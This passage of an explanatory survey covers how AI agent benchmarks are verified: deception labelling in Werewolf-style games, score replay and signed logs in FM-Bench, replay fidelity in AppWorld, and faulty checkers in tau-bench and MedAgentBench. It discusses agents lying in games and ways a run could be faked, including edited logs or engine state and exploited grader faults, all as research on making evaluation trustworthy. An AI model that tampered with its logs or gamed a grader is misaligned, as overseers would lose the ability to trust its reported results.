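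A more detailed log of the same games wouldn't settle the matter, because it wouldn't show how the agents would have played with different prompts. Gao and colleagues propose two further conditions. One would shuffle the estimates while keeping their format. If the win rate stayed similar, that would suggest the content of the estimates hardly mattered. The other would use a prompt written without a section for estimates.

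In an 80-game test of whether agents should follow the estimates more closely, the match rate rose only from 25% to 28% under a more forceful instruction. The good side's win rate was 0.362 with that instruction and 0.412 without it, a difference well within chance. All 1,080 games used a single model, deepseek-chat, so other models may respond differently. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes newer models coordinating elaborate bluffs in a related game, Blood on the Clocktower. With such players, more of the gaps might be strategic.

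### The estimate is not the model's belief

The estimates come from a hand-written formula outside the model, so an agent that ignores one may be acting consistently on a different belief.

Evaluators can ask the agent what it believes. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used logs of 200 seven-player games to reconstruct what a good-side player had seen before and after an accusation. The study showed these views to 40 models and asked each model how suspicious it was of the players involved, on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was good and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. These ratings measure the beliefs a model reports when it reads the log, which may differ from what the original player believed.

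Stated beliefs also don't reliably predict actions. Kingston and colleagues asked three small models for their beliefs in a separate call during card, dice and board games, then checked whether each action was a best response to the stated belief. Where the models' actions varied enough to test this, two models beat chance by 19 and 17 percentage points, while the third did slightly worse than chance. The belief and action calls described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch.

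A third method is to train simple classifiers to predict hidden facts about a game from a model's internal activity. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, and the classifiers' predictions were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. However, information can be present in a model without affecting its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give three examples, from a maze-like world, of a model correctly reporting that a wall blocked its way and still trying to walk into it.

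### WOLF and its self-reported lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-player version of Werewolf with an engine that knows every role. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it withheld, distorted or invented information or diverted attention. The other players then judge the statement without seeing this report. The paper doesn't use the engine's list of roles to label statements, though the list might seem well suited to identifying lies.

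Villagers marked 107 of their 150 statements (71%) as deceptive, and werewolves marked 56 of 74 (76%). Villagers have no secret role to protect, so the label evidently covers much more than lying. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out.

The self-reports are also used to score how well the other players detect deception. Speakers had labeled as deceptive about 72% of the statements that other players flagged. But speakers labeled 69.4% of all statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have done almost as well.

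WOLF can't provide a reliable rate of lying either, because its figures conflict. Its summary reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolves' turns, while its detailed results cover 324 statements and give an overall rate of 69.4%. Agarwal and colleagues released the logs for relabeling, so someone could rescore the statements against the true roles.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) labels statements in a Werewolf-style game as true, false or neutral based on the players' actual roles. Those roles can change overnight, so a player who doesn't know about a change can sincerely make a false claim. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses a cruder method for the similar game Mafia. It counts everything a mafia player says as a lie, which would include a truthful remark about yesterday's vote.

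### False statements and intent to deceive

These invented statements show why neither the speaker's role nor the truth of the words is enough to identify deception:

| Speaker and statement | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf: "I am the seer." | No | No | Yes |
| Villager, after a wrong guess: "Player 5 is a werewolf." | No | Yes | No |
| Seer, hiding from the werewolves: "I am a villager." | No | No | Yes |
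| Werewolf, diverting suspicion: "Player 5 voted against the seer." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evaluators can settle the second column from the engine's records. They need only the players' roles to check the first three statements, but they need the event log for the last. They also have to turn each sentence into a claim they can check. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) makes this easier by having each Werewolf agent write a structured claim before putting it into ordinary language. The game record keeps the structured version, while the other players see only the sentence.

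The third column requires evidence about the speaker. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and accepts three kinds of evidence of that belief. The first is clear information in the text the model received. A werewolf's prompt states its role, so a log of that prompt is good evidence that "I am the seer" was a knowing falsehood. The second is a change in the model's answer after the evaluator removes a pressure to lie. The third is training that the model could not have done well on without learning the fact.

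The true roles show only that the villager's accusation was wrong. The prompt does not show whether the villager believed it, so an evaluator would have to find that out another way.

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition. To establish intent, an evaluator needs evidence of what the speaker was trying to make others believe. A werewolf's instructions to mislead provide a motive, but they don't show the purpose of each sentence. Private reasoning such as "I left this out to protect my role" is more specific, though a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its words. For a stronger test, an evaluator could repeat the same moment with and without a reason to mislead and check whether the statement changes.

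Checking only for falsehoods could miss much of the deception in these games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 1,100 simulated games of Among Us, another game with hidden roles, and found that agents deceived mostly by being evasive or ambiguous and seldom by saying something false.

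## FM-Bench: verifying submitted scores by replay

It is easier to verify a score than to work out what a Werewolf player believed, which evaluators can't tell even from a complete record of the game. A server can rerun the recorded actions to check what score they produce. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years, and a server verifies each submitted run by re-executing its log.

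All 16 clubs start with the same budget and choose 25 players from the same pool. Each manager then trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and picks lineups. The club's board can fire a manager who does badly. The engine advances one day at a time and stops 340 to 400 times for decisions, which the agent makes through 26 tools. The engine state includes players' true ability, which no club can see. In the solo version, scripts run the 15 rival clubs. In the Arena, 15 models and one script compete in the same world.

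The engine calculates the score without a human or model judge. For a club that has gained value and whose manager lasted all 20 years, the formula is:

score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is the club's honours points, with 100 for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the growth in the club's net worth and M is the value of its squad, both in millions and adjusted for inflation. Because of the logarithms, each further title adds less to the score, with the first adding 17.7 points and the second 8.7. In one run, Claude Fable 5 collected 1,400 honours points, which contributed about 57 of its 94.6 points. It also had the best solo average, at 90.94 over three worlds.

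### From signed submission to recomputed score

Everything in an FM-Bench world follows from the seed and the managers' decisions, so an input log is enough to rebuild a run. The verification chain has four steps:

1. The engine generates the world from a seed, including the players available in the draft.
2. As the agent plays, the program running it writes every successful action to an audit log that the agent never sees. The result file also identifies the engine version, its settings and the version of the scoring formula.
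3. The submission carries an HMAC signature, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. Someone without the key can't change the data and produce a matching code.
4. The server re-executes the actions and calculates the score from the resulting states.

The server takes the decisions from the log instead of calling the model, so checking a run is much cheaper than producing it. The engine can simulate 20 years with scripted managers in 76 seconds on one processor core, while the model calls for a full run cost between $18 and $191.

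Wang and colleagues also used re-execution to study how the models managed their clubs. They paused the replays at each action and read facts that the log doesn't contain, such as how long a player's contract had left. Claude Fable 5 typically opened renewal talks 18 months before a contract expired, while Claude Opus 4.8 waited until 10 months before.

Replays were used only if they reproduced the published score, and all 30 did. They seem to cover only 15 of the 45 runs behind the solo results, each replayed twice, though Wang and colleagues state that every reported result replays exactly.

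### A separate draw for each event

Like MARL-BattleGrounds, FM-Bench computes each random number from the seed and a key. The key consists of the domain (the kind of event), the entity (such as a player) and the day. In this invented example, the engine draws a number to decide whether player 7 gets injured on day 40. The last column shows what happens if something else draws an extra number on day 39.

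| Generator | Injury draw | Injury draw after an extra draw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: next number in the sequence | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Keyed: computed from (injury, player 7, day 40) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The extra draw changes nothing with the keyed generator, but with the ordinary generator it could cause a healthy player to get injured, much as the puff of dust changed where the toy agent slipped.

An unchanged engine would replay an unchanged log correctly with either generator, but keyed draws help when runs differ. For example, if two models manage the same club in the same world, one model's extra transfer bids don't change the draw for an unrelated injury. Their results therefore depend less on luck, although a decision can still change how likely an injury is.

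### An open engine with secret worlds

Keyed draws also let anyone who has the engine and the seed compute a later draw directly, without simulating the days before it. Wang and colleagues used a script, called the oracle, to measure how useful hidden information can be. The oracle reads players' true ability and even the draw that will settle a negotiation, but it has the same tools and limits as every other manager.

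The oracle bids exactly what a seller will accept, so it needs one offer per signing, while the median model needed 30. The oracle averaged 95.54 points, against 17.05 for a careful script that could not see hidden information. Part of that gap comes from the oracle's more sophisticated strategy, but an entrant could still gain a lot by knowing the seed.

The organisers want people to be able to inspect the engine, so they keep the seeds secret instead. They compute each seed from a secret value, called the salt, and a public value, called the nonce:

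seed = HMAC-SHA256(secret salt, public nonce)

Entrants can read the engine's code and the nonce, but they can't compute the seed without the salt. They therefore can't build the scored world in advance and search it for the best decisions, though they can practise in other worlds. After each round closes, the organisers disclose the seeds, and anyone with the logs can replay the runs and check the scores.

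This works only if entrants can't inspect the machine running the engine during the round, because the engine needs the seed. Disclosing a seed also doesn't show that the organisers chose it fairly. To show that, they could publish a fingerprint of the salt before the round and the salt itself afterwards.

The published results come from the plain seeds 1, 1024, 2026 and 7. Anyone can now rebuild the worlds these seeds generate and prepare for them, so a later high score in one would be weaker evidence of skill.

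### Resuming an interrupted run

Several runs stopped partway because a model provider had an outage or the account ran out of credit. The software flushes log entries to disk during play, so they survive a crash. It could therefore restore the engine state from the log and resume the runs without new charges for completed turns.

FM-Bench agents are unusually easy to resume because they start a new conversation at every decision stop and carry over only a notebook, which they write through the benchmark's tools. Many other agents would also need their earlier conversation restored. A resumed run has the same past as the interrupted one, but the model might have made different choices without the interruption, because its answers vary.

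### What a matching score proves

If the scores match, this list of actions produces this score in this world under this version of the engine. That rules out some forms of cheating but not others:

| What an entrant might do | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| Claim 90 points for a run that earned 60 | The score is 60 |
| Add a purchase that the club can't afford | The engine rejects the purchase |
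| Let a person make the decisions | The score matches |
| Play the same world five times and submit the best run | The score matches |
| Exploit a flaw in the rules | The score matches |

A person's run could plausibly pass for a model's. Six people played FM-Bench through a web page whose buttons correspond to the agents' tools. The best of them scored 74.64, almost the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's average of 74.59. Wang and colleagues kept full transcripts of their models' runs, which are better evidence of who made the decisions than a list of actions. But a dishonest entrant could invent a transcript too. Organisers can avoid the problem by calling the model themselves.

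Discarding bad runs can also raise a score. If an agent's scores in one world follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 12 points above the agent's mean. Wang and colleagues state that they ran each model once per world and did not select among runs, but replay can't confirm this. If organisers gave every attempt its own nonce, they could at least see which attempts were never submitted.

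A flaw in the rules would affect the original run and the replay equally. While designing FM-Bench, Wang and colleagues rejected one version of the scoring formula because managers could raise their scores just by buying players. A run that used this trick would have passed verification. Replay also can't show whether success in FM-Bench predicts success at managing anything else, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is untested.

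### Protecting the log

Verification by replay assumes that the agent can't write to the engine state or the log, as does any evaluation that treats a log as ground truth. If an agent gave its club extra money by editing the engine state, a clean re-execution would usually expose the change, because the logged actions would not produce the money. Editing the log is more dangerous, because if an agent replaced a bad transfer with a good one before the log was signed, the server would verify a history that never happened. In FM-Bench, the agent can act only through the tools, and a separate program writes the log.

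Software that keeps an append-only log adds entries and never changes old ones, but someone with access to the file can still replace it with an edited copy. A log is tamper-evident only if such a change would leave a detectable trace. Li, Liu and Liu (2026) make this distinction in *VST* for a system that records messages between agents searching for trading signals. They call its log append-only and say they do not claim it is tamper-evident. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also don't claim that the system can recover if it crashes while saving a new state.

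One way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

h(n) = hash(h(n−1), entry n)

If someone edits entry 3, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the fingerprints, so the last fingerprint has to be stored where that person can't change it, for example with the organisers.

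According to its documentation, Bernstein, a program for running AI agents, keeps a chained log and seals the log's final value in a separate record when a run ends. Sealing can expose later edits, but it can't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. The documentation also warns that model providers can alter the context on their own servers, so even an unedited log of requests shows only what the user's software sent, which may differ from what the model processed.

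### Publishing replays without the engine

Some benchmarks publish their logs but not the program that produced them. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game in which two models scout a small map, build armies and race to launch a nuclear weapon. Ricci released a viewer and the replays of all 54 matches, but shares the engine only on request so that future models can't train on its code. Salted seeds would hide a particular world, but a model could still learn the rules and good strategies from an open engine.

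The replays are state logs that include the board, each player's actions and the cells each player could see. Readers can use them to check many of the findings. For example, the engine rejected 101 actions because they involved a cell outside the player's view, and readers can compare those actions with the recorded visible cells. But readers can't re-execute the actions to check whether the rules produce the recorded boards, because that would require the engine or a copy of it, like the one Straka and colleagues built for Generals.io.

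The engine would also help readers interpret the files. The 54 matches used seven versions of it, and one update halved the health of each player's base, which made it easier to win with tanks. Nuclear launches decided 85% of all matches but 78% of the 36 played after that update. Ricci reports both figures and treats 78% as the better estimate. The files also contain two entries for each of the 46 launches because the software saved an extra frame to display each explosion, so a reader who missed Ricci's explanation would count 92 launches.

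In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) released the logs of 999 games in which seven models talk, make speeches and vote one another out. The eliminated players then choose the winner. Murphy also published code that recalculates the rankings from the logs, but the code that ran the games is not due for release until after peer review.

Not having the code matters less here than in Age of LLM, because readers can count the votes themselves and confirm most eliminations, except for ties, which the engine breaks at random. Without the code, it is harder to check how the software built each model's prompt or extracted a vote from an unclear answer. The ranking includes only completed games in which the software could identify a winner, so recalculating it can't show whether the excluded games would have changed the order.

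### Auditing the tasks, the answers and the scores

A correct score can still be misleading if the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or someone chose the tasks to favour one model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *BTS-AgentBench*, therefore audit these things separately. Their program turns sensor records from real buildings into 532 tasks, in which an agent uses read-only tools to answer a building operator's questions. They use three kinds of replay:

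- **Selection replay** runs the task-selection program again and checks that it picks the same tasks in the same order.
- **Artifact replay** recalculates the reference answers from the sensor data.
- **Trajectory rescoring** applies the scoring program to stored runs.

In one task, the operator asks for the air-pressure reading nearest to 07:03. The sensor has no reading at exactly that time but recorded 12.9457 about 24 seconds later. Artifact replay finds this reading again in the raw data, so a mistake in the stored answer would show up as a mismatch. Rescoring alone would miss the mistake, because it would compare each run with the same wrong answer.

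Kim and Lee rebuilt the whole benchmark twice, and both rebuilds matched the released files byte for byte. A separate check against the raw data covered 261 intermediate and final results from the 89 test tasks and found no mismatches. However, selection replay starts from a fixed catalogue that links sensors to rooms and equipment, so any error in the catalogue would recur in every rebuild. Selection replay also can't show that the selected tasks are representative.

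The scoring program gives the same verdict each time, but there is weaker evidence that its verdicts are right. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had passed the check on the final answer. In 202 of the 216, the detailed records showed failures that checking only the final answer would have missed, such as using the wrong sensor or skipping a step. The count of 202 depends partly on how many steps the scoring program requires.

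Two reviewers also examined 87 stored runs, including 31 that the program had marked as failed. Both considered the answers acceptable in 30 of those 31. Those runs may still have broken other requirements, but the review doesn't settle this because one reviewer could not decide whether 85 of the 87 runs met their full requirements, while the other accepted 86.

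## AppWorld: deciding which state must match

The server verifies an FM-Bench run by comparing one number, the score. A run in AppWorld, a test environment for agents that use everyday apps, changes several databases, so anyone replaying it must decide which database contents have to match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 old runs and found that between 42 and 70 matched, depending on what they compared and how they handled the random number generator.

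AppWorld has nine simulated apps, including versions of Spotify and Venmo. According to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), an agent operates them through 457 functions, and about a hundred simulated people have accounts. In one task, the agent has to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 22 followers. It can do this in any order, so AppWorld doesn't compare its steps with a model solution. Tests then check that the databases contain the required changes and no collateral damage, and the agent passes only if every test passes.

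### Replaying 71 failed runs

Liu and Lu used an archive of 147 runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent wrote a short piece of Python code, read its output, then wrote the next piece. Liu and Lu replayed all 71 failed runs because researchers often reuse such runs to look for the mistake or test a correction. They executed the archived code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, so no language model took part.

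They replayed each run in two settings. In the first, they used the archive's declared settings as far as they could reconstruct them, with the random number generator seeded once at the start. In the second, they also reset the generator to the same seed before each piece of code. They made three comparisons:

- **Printed output:** everything the code printed had to be the same, apart from line endings and surrounding spaces.
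- **Database changes:** the 12 files that list a run's changes had to match byte for byte. Liu and Lu saved the replay's files before grading.
- **Verdict:** the result and the numbers of passed and failed tests had to match, though not necessarily which tests they were.

They replayed every run twice in each setting, and both replays had to match:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each piece of code |
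|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict alone | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run was too slow to finish, so no row reaches 71. Its replays completed at most 91 of 99 steps, even with ten minutes per attempt. In the second setting, two more runs failed the strictest comparison because the wording of a Python error message differed slightly.

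### Changed text and changed rows

With the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the first difference was in text that depended on a login token, a string sent with later calls to prove that the user has logged in. AppWorld chooses each token's expiry time at random, so the token depends on the random number generator's position. All 41 runs with at most one login request matched both with the declared settings and with the resets. Of the 30 runs with more than one, 1 matched with the declared settings and 27 with the resets.

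Liu and Lu had stopped these 25 replays at the first difference. When they ran the rest of the code, 24 finished with the right database changes and verdict, and the other was the slow run. The strict comparison therefore makes replay look much less reliable at reproducing the end of a run than it was. The changed text could still matter with a live agent, which might respond to it differently.

The other four runs printed the right output and received the right verdict, but their database changes differed. Two files can list the same changes in a different order, so Liu and Lu checked the final contents by sorting and comparing the rows of every table. The phone app's data did differ, including user records, text messages and password-reset codes. Each setting gave the same rows when repeated, and only the setting with resets matched the archive.

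AppWorld's tests check the task's requirements rather than every row, so the matching verdicts don't mean that it graded these four runs wrongly. The four runs come from only two groups of similar tasks, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated runs would be.

### Same call, same response, different rows

One run, with 20 logins, passed all three comparisons in both settings. The rows of every table also matched at the end. However, the two replays left their random number generators at different positions, which none of the comparisons checked.

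Liu and Lu then added the same call to both replays, asking AppWorld to send a password-reset code to a particular email address. Both replays returned the same response, but they wrote different rows to the Spotify and Gmail databases. The numbers in this table are invented to show how that can happen:

| | Declared settings | Generator reset before each piece of code |
|---|---|---|
| Rows before the call | Same | Same |
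| Generator's next number | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Response to the call | "Code sent" | "Code sent" |
| Reset code in the database | 4807 | 9112 |

When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed just before the call, the rows matched. Each version gave the same result every time they repeated it. The toy agent was in the same situation at tick 4, when it stood at position 3 in both runs but was about to receive different numbers.

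Either reset code is valid, so neither replay is wrong. But if a later recorded action contained the code 4807, that action would work in the first replay and fail in the second. An evaluator may need the generator's position to continue the run, but doesn't need it just to find out how the original run ended.

The login tokens in this run caused a similar problem. With the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens, but with the resets they all produced the same one. Liu and Lu logged out with the latest token and then tried to create a playlist with the first. This worked in the replay with declared settings but failed in the replay with resets, because logging out had cancelled the only token. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases could not reveal the difference.

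The original run also used only one token, which suggests that its software reset the generator in a similar way. Liu and Lu could not confirm this, and they don't recommend such resets as a general rule.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how often leaving the generator's position out of a saved state changes what happens next. In AgentCE-Bench, a test environment where tools can fail at random, they saved the state partway through 24 runs, restored it, and let a fixed script continue. Although the saved and restored states had identical fingerprints, the restored runs diverged from the originals in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. When they also saved and restored the generator's position, no runs diverged.

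Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored five copies of each state. The copies always agreed, because they all resumed from the same wrong position in the random sequence. Agreement between replays therefore does not prove that they match the original. The final grades would not have revealed the problem either. They never differed, probably because the script retried failed tools until they worked.

In AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of saved database files for five tasks, and all 25 restored copies behaved alike. They first had to clear the database connections that AppWorld keeps in memory, because otherwise the program kept using the old data without giving an error message.

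### A check on a second benchmark

Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests agents on simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. They did this twice for each run and found no discrepancy in the tool results, the public state or the verdicts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they picked the runs to cover different services, and 73 of the 98 calls still went to the file system.

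The public state also omits the file system's current directory, and Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-Bench* that BFCL's checker doesn't compare it. An agent can move to the wrong folder and still pass unless a later call exposes the mistake. Liu and Lu demonstrated this with two copies of a file system, one complete and one restored from part of the public state. Both passed BFCL's state check, but the same command then created a file in a subfolder of one copy and in the top folder of the other.

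Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of BFCL's 128 functions and compared the state before and after, including private data. They found 49 functions that change something. The function that changes directory was the only one whose effects BFCL's checker could not detect at all, so adding the current directory to the comparison would fix this gap.

Liu and Lu's main results come from failed runs by one agent in an old version of AppWorld. They chose the password-reset and login-token examples to explain how hidden state works, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it causes trouble. Eight of their 66 follow-up replays didn't finish. Liu and Lu did not test whether these differences would change the conclusions of research that uses replays to debug agents.

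### Decisions, tools and order

In Liu and Lu's study, the agent's code was fixed. When the agent itself runs again, evaluators also have to decide which parts of its behaviour should repeat. *Replayable Financial Agents* compares 2,957 recorded runs at three levels: the final decision, the set of tools the agent used, and the order in which it used them. A case counts as matching only if all its runs agree. These are three of the results:

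| Agent and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% of cases | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance alerts | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance alerts | 86% | 100% | 92% |

In one data-error case, a trade had a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but in the first run it also called a tool that escalates the case to a person. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern in three cases, where the order of tools stayed the same but the decision changed.

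Whether a difference matters depends on the task. Changing the order of two independent lookups may be harmless, while an extra escalation may take up someone's time. Even the strictest of these comparisons leaves out the inputs to each tool, so two runs could match even if the agent looked up different customers. An agent can also score 100% without ever calling a tool, as Granite 3.3 did on the compliance alerts.

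These percentages also depend on the number of runs per case. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Claude Sonnet 4 had three runs per case and GPT-OSS 20B had eight, so the table doesn't show which is more consistent.

### Checkers that disturb the evidence

Liu and Lu compared database changes that they had saved before grading. When they instead exported the changes after grading, 10 of the 68 matching replays in the setting with resets no longer matched. Running the grader in the same program had redirected some of AppWorld's database connections to the input databases, so the export function read those databases instead of the ones with the agent's changes. The agent's data was still intact, and Liu and Lu fixed all ten cases by keeping the original connections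 and exporting through them. They found no evidence that the grades were wrong.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports that a similar problem did produce wrong verdicts on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The τ-bench checker records the state of the agent's database, resets the database, runs the reference solution, and compares the two results. It never restores the agent's version, which doesn't affect the first verdict. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's changes, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye would pass the database check.

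Chen corrected the verdicts by re-executing the recorded tool calls on a clean database. Across 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place (98.0%) to third (64.4%), and Qwen3.7-Plus rose from second (97.7%) to first (73.1%). Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over Qwen3.8-Max is too small to rule out chance.

Two checks give good evidence that the replays were accurate. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character. Replay also reproduced every database verdict for another 137 runs, which the fault could not have affected because they had stopped at the step limit. The correction doesn't imply that τ-bench's published scores were inflated, because τ-bench's own software uses the first verdict.

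But τ-bench's checker can also contaminate the log, because it adds the reference solution's actions to the list of the agent's actions. Chen cites an audit by the GitHub user YangzeLiu, who found these additions in 1,523 of 2,334 public records of airline tasks. In 58 records, the log contained the complete correct sequence even though the agent never called any tools. Anyone who treated such a log as ground truth would credit the agent with work it didn't do. Chen avoided this problem by using a separate record that the agent's own program made.

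Chen also developed checks for finding such faults and tested them on deliberately broken checkers, as Che and colleagues tested theirs on broken games. Chen's checks caught 54 of 57 combinations of fault and test domain. Chen could not apply the method to AppWorld, because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's recorded calls.

### Tools that report changes they never made

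A checker can also be wrong because a tool doesn't do what it reports. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven faults. The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated health records. When an agent asks to change a record, the software replies that the request was "executed successfully" but changes nothing. The grader then uses this reply as evidence. The benchmark's designers had documented this behavior but didn't tell the agent. The benchmark's success rate for such tasks therefore measures only whether the agent sent the right request.

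τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has another fault. One tool adds mobile data to a phone line and should refuse if the line is suspended, but someone had disabled that check in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs in which the line was suspended when the agent added data. The grader passed every run with the faulty tool and failed every run after they repaired the tool. None of the reference solutions they replayed adds data to a suspended line, so the experiment doesn't show that the fault has affected any published score.

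### Letting a language model infer the state

All these approaches depend on a working database, which can take a lot of work to build. AppWorld's developers wrote about 60,000 lines of code for the engine and 40,000 for the benchmark over 14 months. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal propose having a language model infer what the database would contain instead of building it. They call this Proxy State-Based Evaluation.

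Each test starts from a written scenario that gives the user's goal, the facts about the account, and the expected final state. For example, a user wants to add $100 to a balance and has a valid way to pay, so the final balance should be $100 higher. Language models simulate the user and the tools. After every tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the whole history and records the current state. At the end, a judge model compares the tracker's final state and the conversation with the scenario.

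The tracker rereads the full history each time so that an early mistake doesn't automatically carry over into later states. Three people checked 50 of its intermediate states and, by majority vote, judged 92% correct. A separate judge found that the simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of runs and the simulated user in 0.67%. With a weaker model as the tracker, the rate for tools rose to 3.61%.

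Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judges agree more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on the main question of whether the agent had reached its goal. Two experts and the judge all agreed on that question in 82.7% of a sample of conversations, compared with 94.7% on each of the two questions about invented information. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the "more than 90%" claim. Three-way agreement is a strict measure, since a disagreement between the two experts lowers the figure whatever the judge decides.

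To test how much the results depend on the choice of models, Chuang and colleagues changed the judge, and then the judge, tracker and simulators together:

| Agent | Default models | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.76% | 75.78% | 86.59% |
| Qwen3-30B after extra training | 77.34% | 71.89% | 79.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08% | 65.79% | 70.56% |
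| Qwen3-235B | 71.74% | 62.22% | 68.61% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64% | 53.75% | 64.59% |

The five agents are in the same order in every column, which is good evidence that the method can rank agents whose abilities differ clearly. The success rates are less reliable. Changing only the judge lowered them by 5 to 12 points, so this test can't establish whether an agent succeeds 85% or 75% of the time.

Chuang and colleagues also used the method for training. Training on successful runs by a stronger model raised Qwen3-30B's success rate on new scenarios by about 12 points. The rate also rose under the other two sets of models, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge. Developers can also use the method to test an agent before its real tools exist.

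However, no independent record exists to settle a dispute about what happened. When a simulated tool reports that it has added $100, the tracker raises the balance because of that report, and nobody can look up the true balance. Rescoring the same log could also give a different verdict, since the tracker and the judge are language models. Running the tracker on AppWorld tasks and comparing its inferred states with the actual databases would test its accuracy directly.

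## The Replay Gap: reusing a log after the agent changes

The AppWorld replays executed the agent's old code unchanged. Evaluators also use old logs to estimate how a different agent would have done, which is harder because a log records only one sequence of actions and results. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this use of logs on software-repair tasks. When a different model took over early in a run, about three-quarters of the new runs diverged from the log at the first action.

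### Why evaluators reuse old runs

Running a new agent costs money, and it can do damage if its tools act on real accounts. *OTROPE* (2026) gives cost and risk as reasons for estimating a language model's performance from stored data. Stored data is commonly used to evaluate routers, which are programs that try to send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Researchers collect every model's answer to every question once, then score any router by looking up the answers of the models it picks.

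Reusing a log works for single questions because the choice of model doesn't change the question. But some routers now switch models partway through an agent's run, where each action affects what the agent sees next.

In this invented example, model A is trying to fix a bug in how a program displays dates. An evaluator wants to know whether switching to model B after step 1 would have helped.

| Step | Model A's log | Replay with model B from step 2 | Live run with model B from step 2 |
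|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files "parser" and "dates" | Same | Same |
| 2 | Opens "parser" and sees its code | Asks for "dates" but gets the code of "parser" | Opens "dates" and sees the bug |
| 3 | Edits "parser"; the tests fail | Edits "parser"; the tests fail | Edits "dates"; the tests pass |

The replay is correct for model B's choice at step 2, because B has received the same input it would have received in a live run. If B's action differs from A's, the update rule produces a different next state and potentially changes every state after it. The log can't supply those states because it contains only the ones that followed A's actions.

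If the evaluator instead looks up a complete run by model B, and B began that run by editing "parser" itself, B's failure there doesn't show what it would have done after A's first step.

### Reweighting the old runs

Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. One standard method, importance sampling, gives each logged run a weight:

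w = product over all steps t of p_new(a(t) | h(t)) / p_old(a(t) | h(t))

Here h(t) is what the agent had seen by step t, and the two probabilities are the new and old agents' chances of taking the recorded action. The average of weight times score estimates the new agent's score.

Reweighting is unreliable for long runs. If the new model is half as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a one-step run gets a weight of 0.5, but a 50-step run gets less than a quadrillionth. The estimate then depends on the few runs, if any, that the new model could plausibly have produced. Reweighting also can't supply the result of an action that the old model never took. Gonuguntla points out that both problems are severe for language-model agents, which can write any text as an action.

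Researchers are looking for ways to avoid this problem. *OTROPE* compares responses by meaning instead of relying on the probability of their exact words. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to simulate the new agent's runs. This avoids calculating the ratios, but any error in the simulator becomes an error in the estimate.

### Switching models partway through a repair

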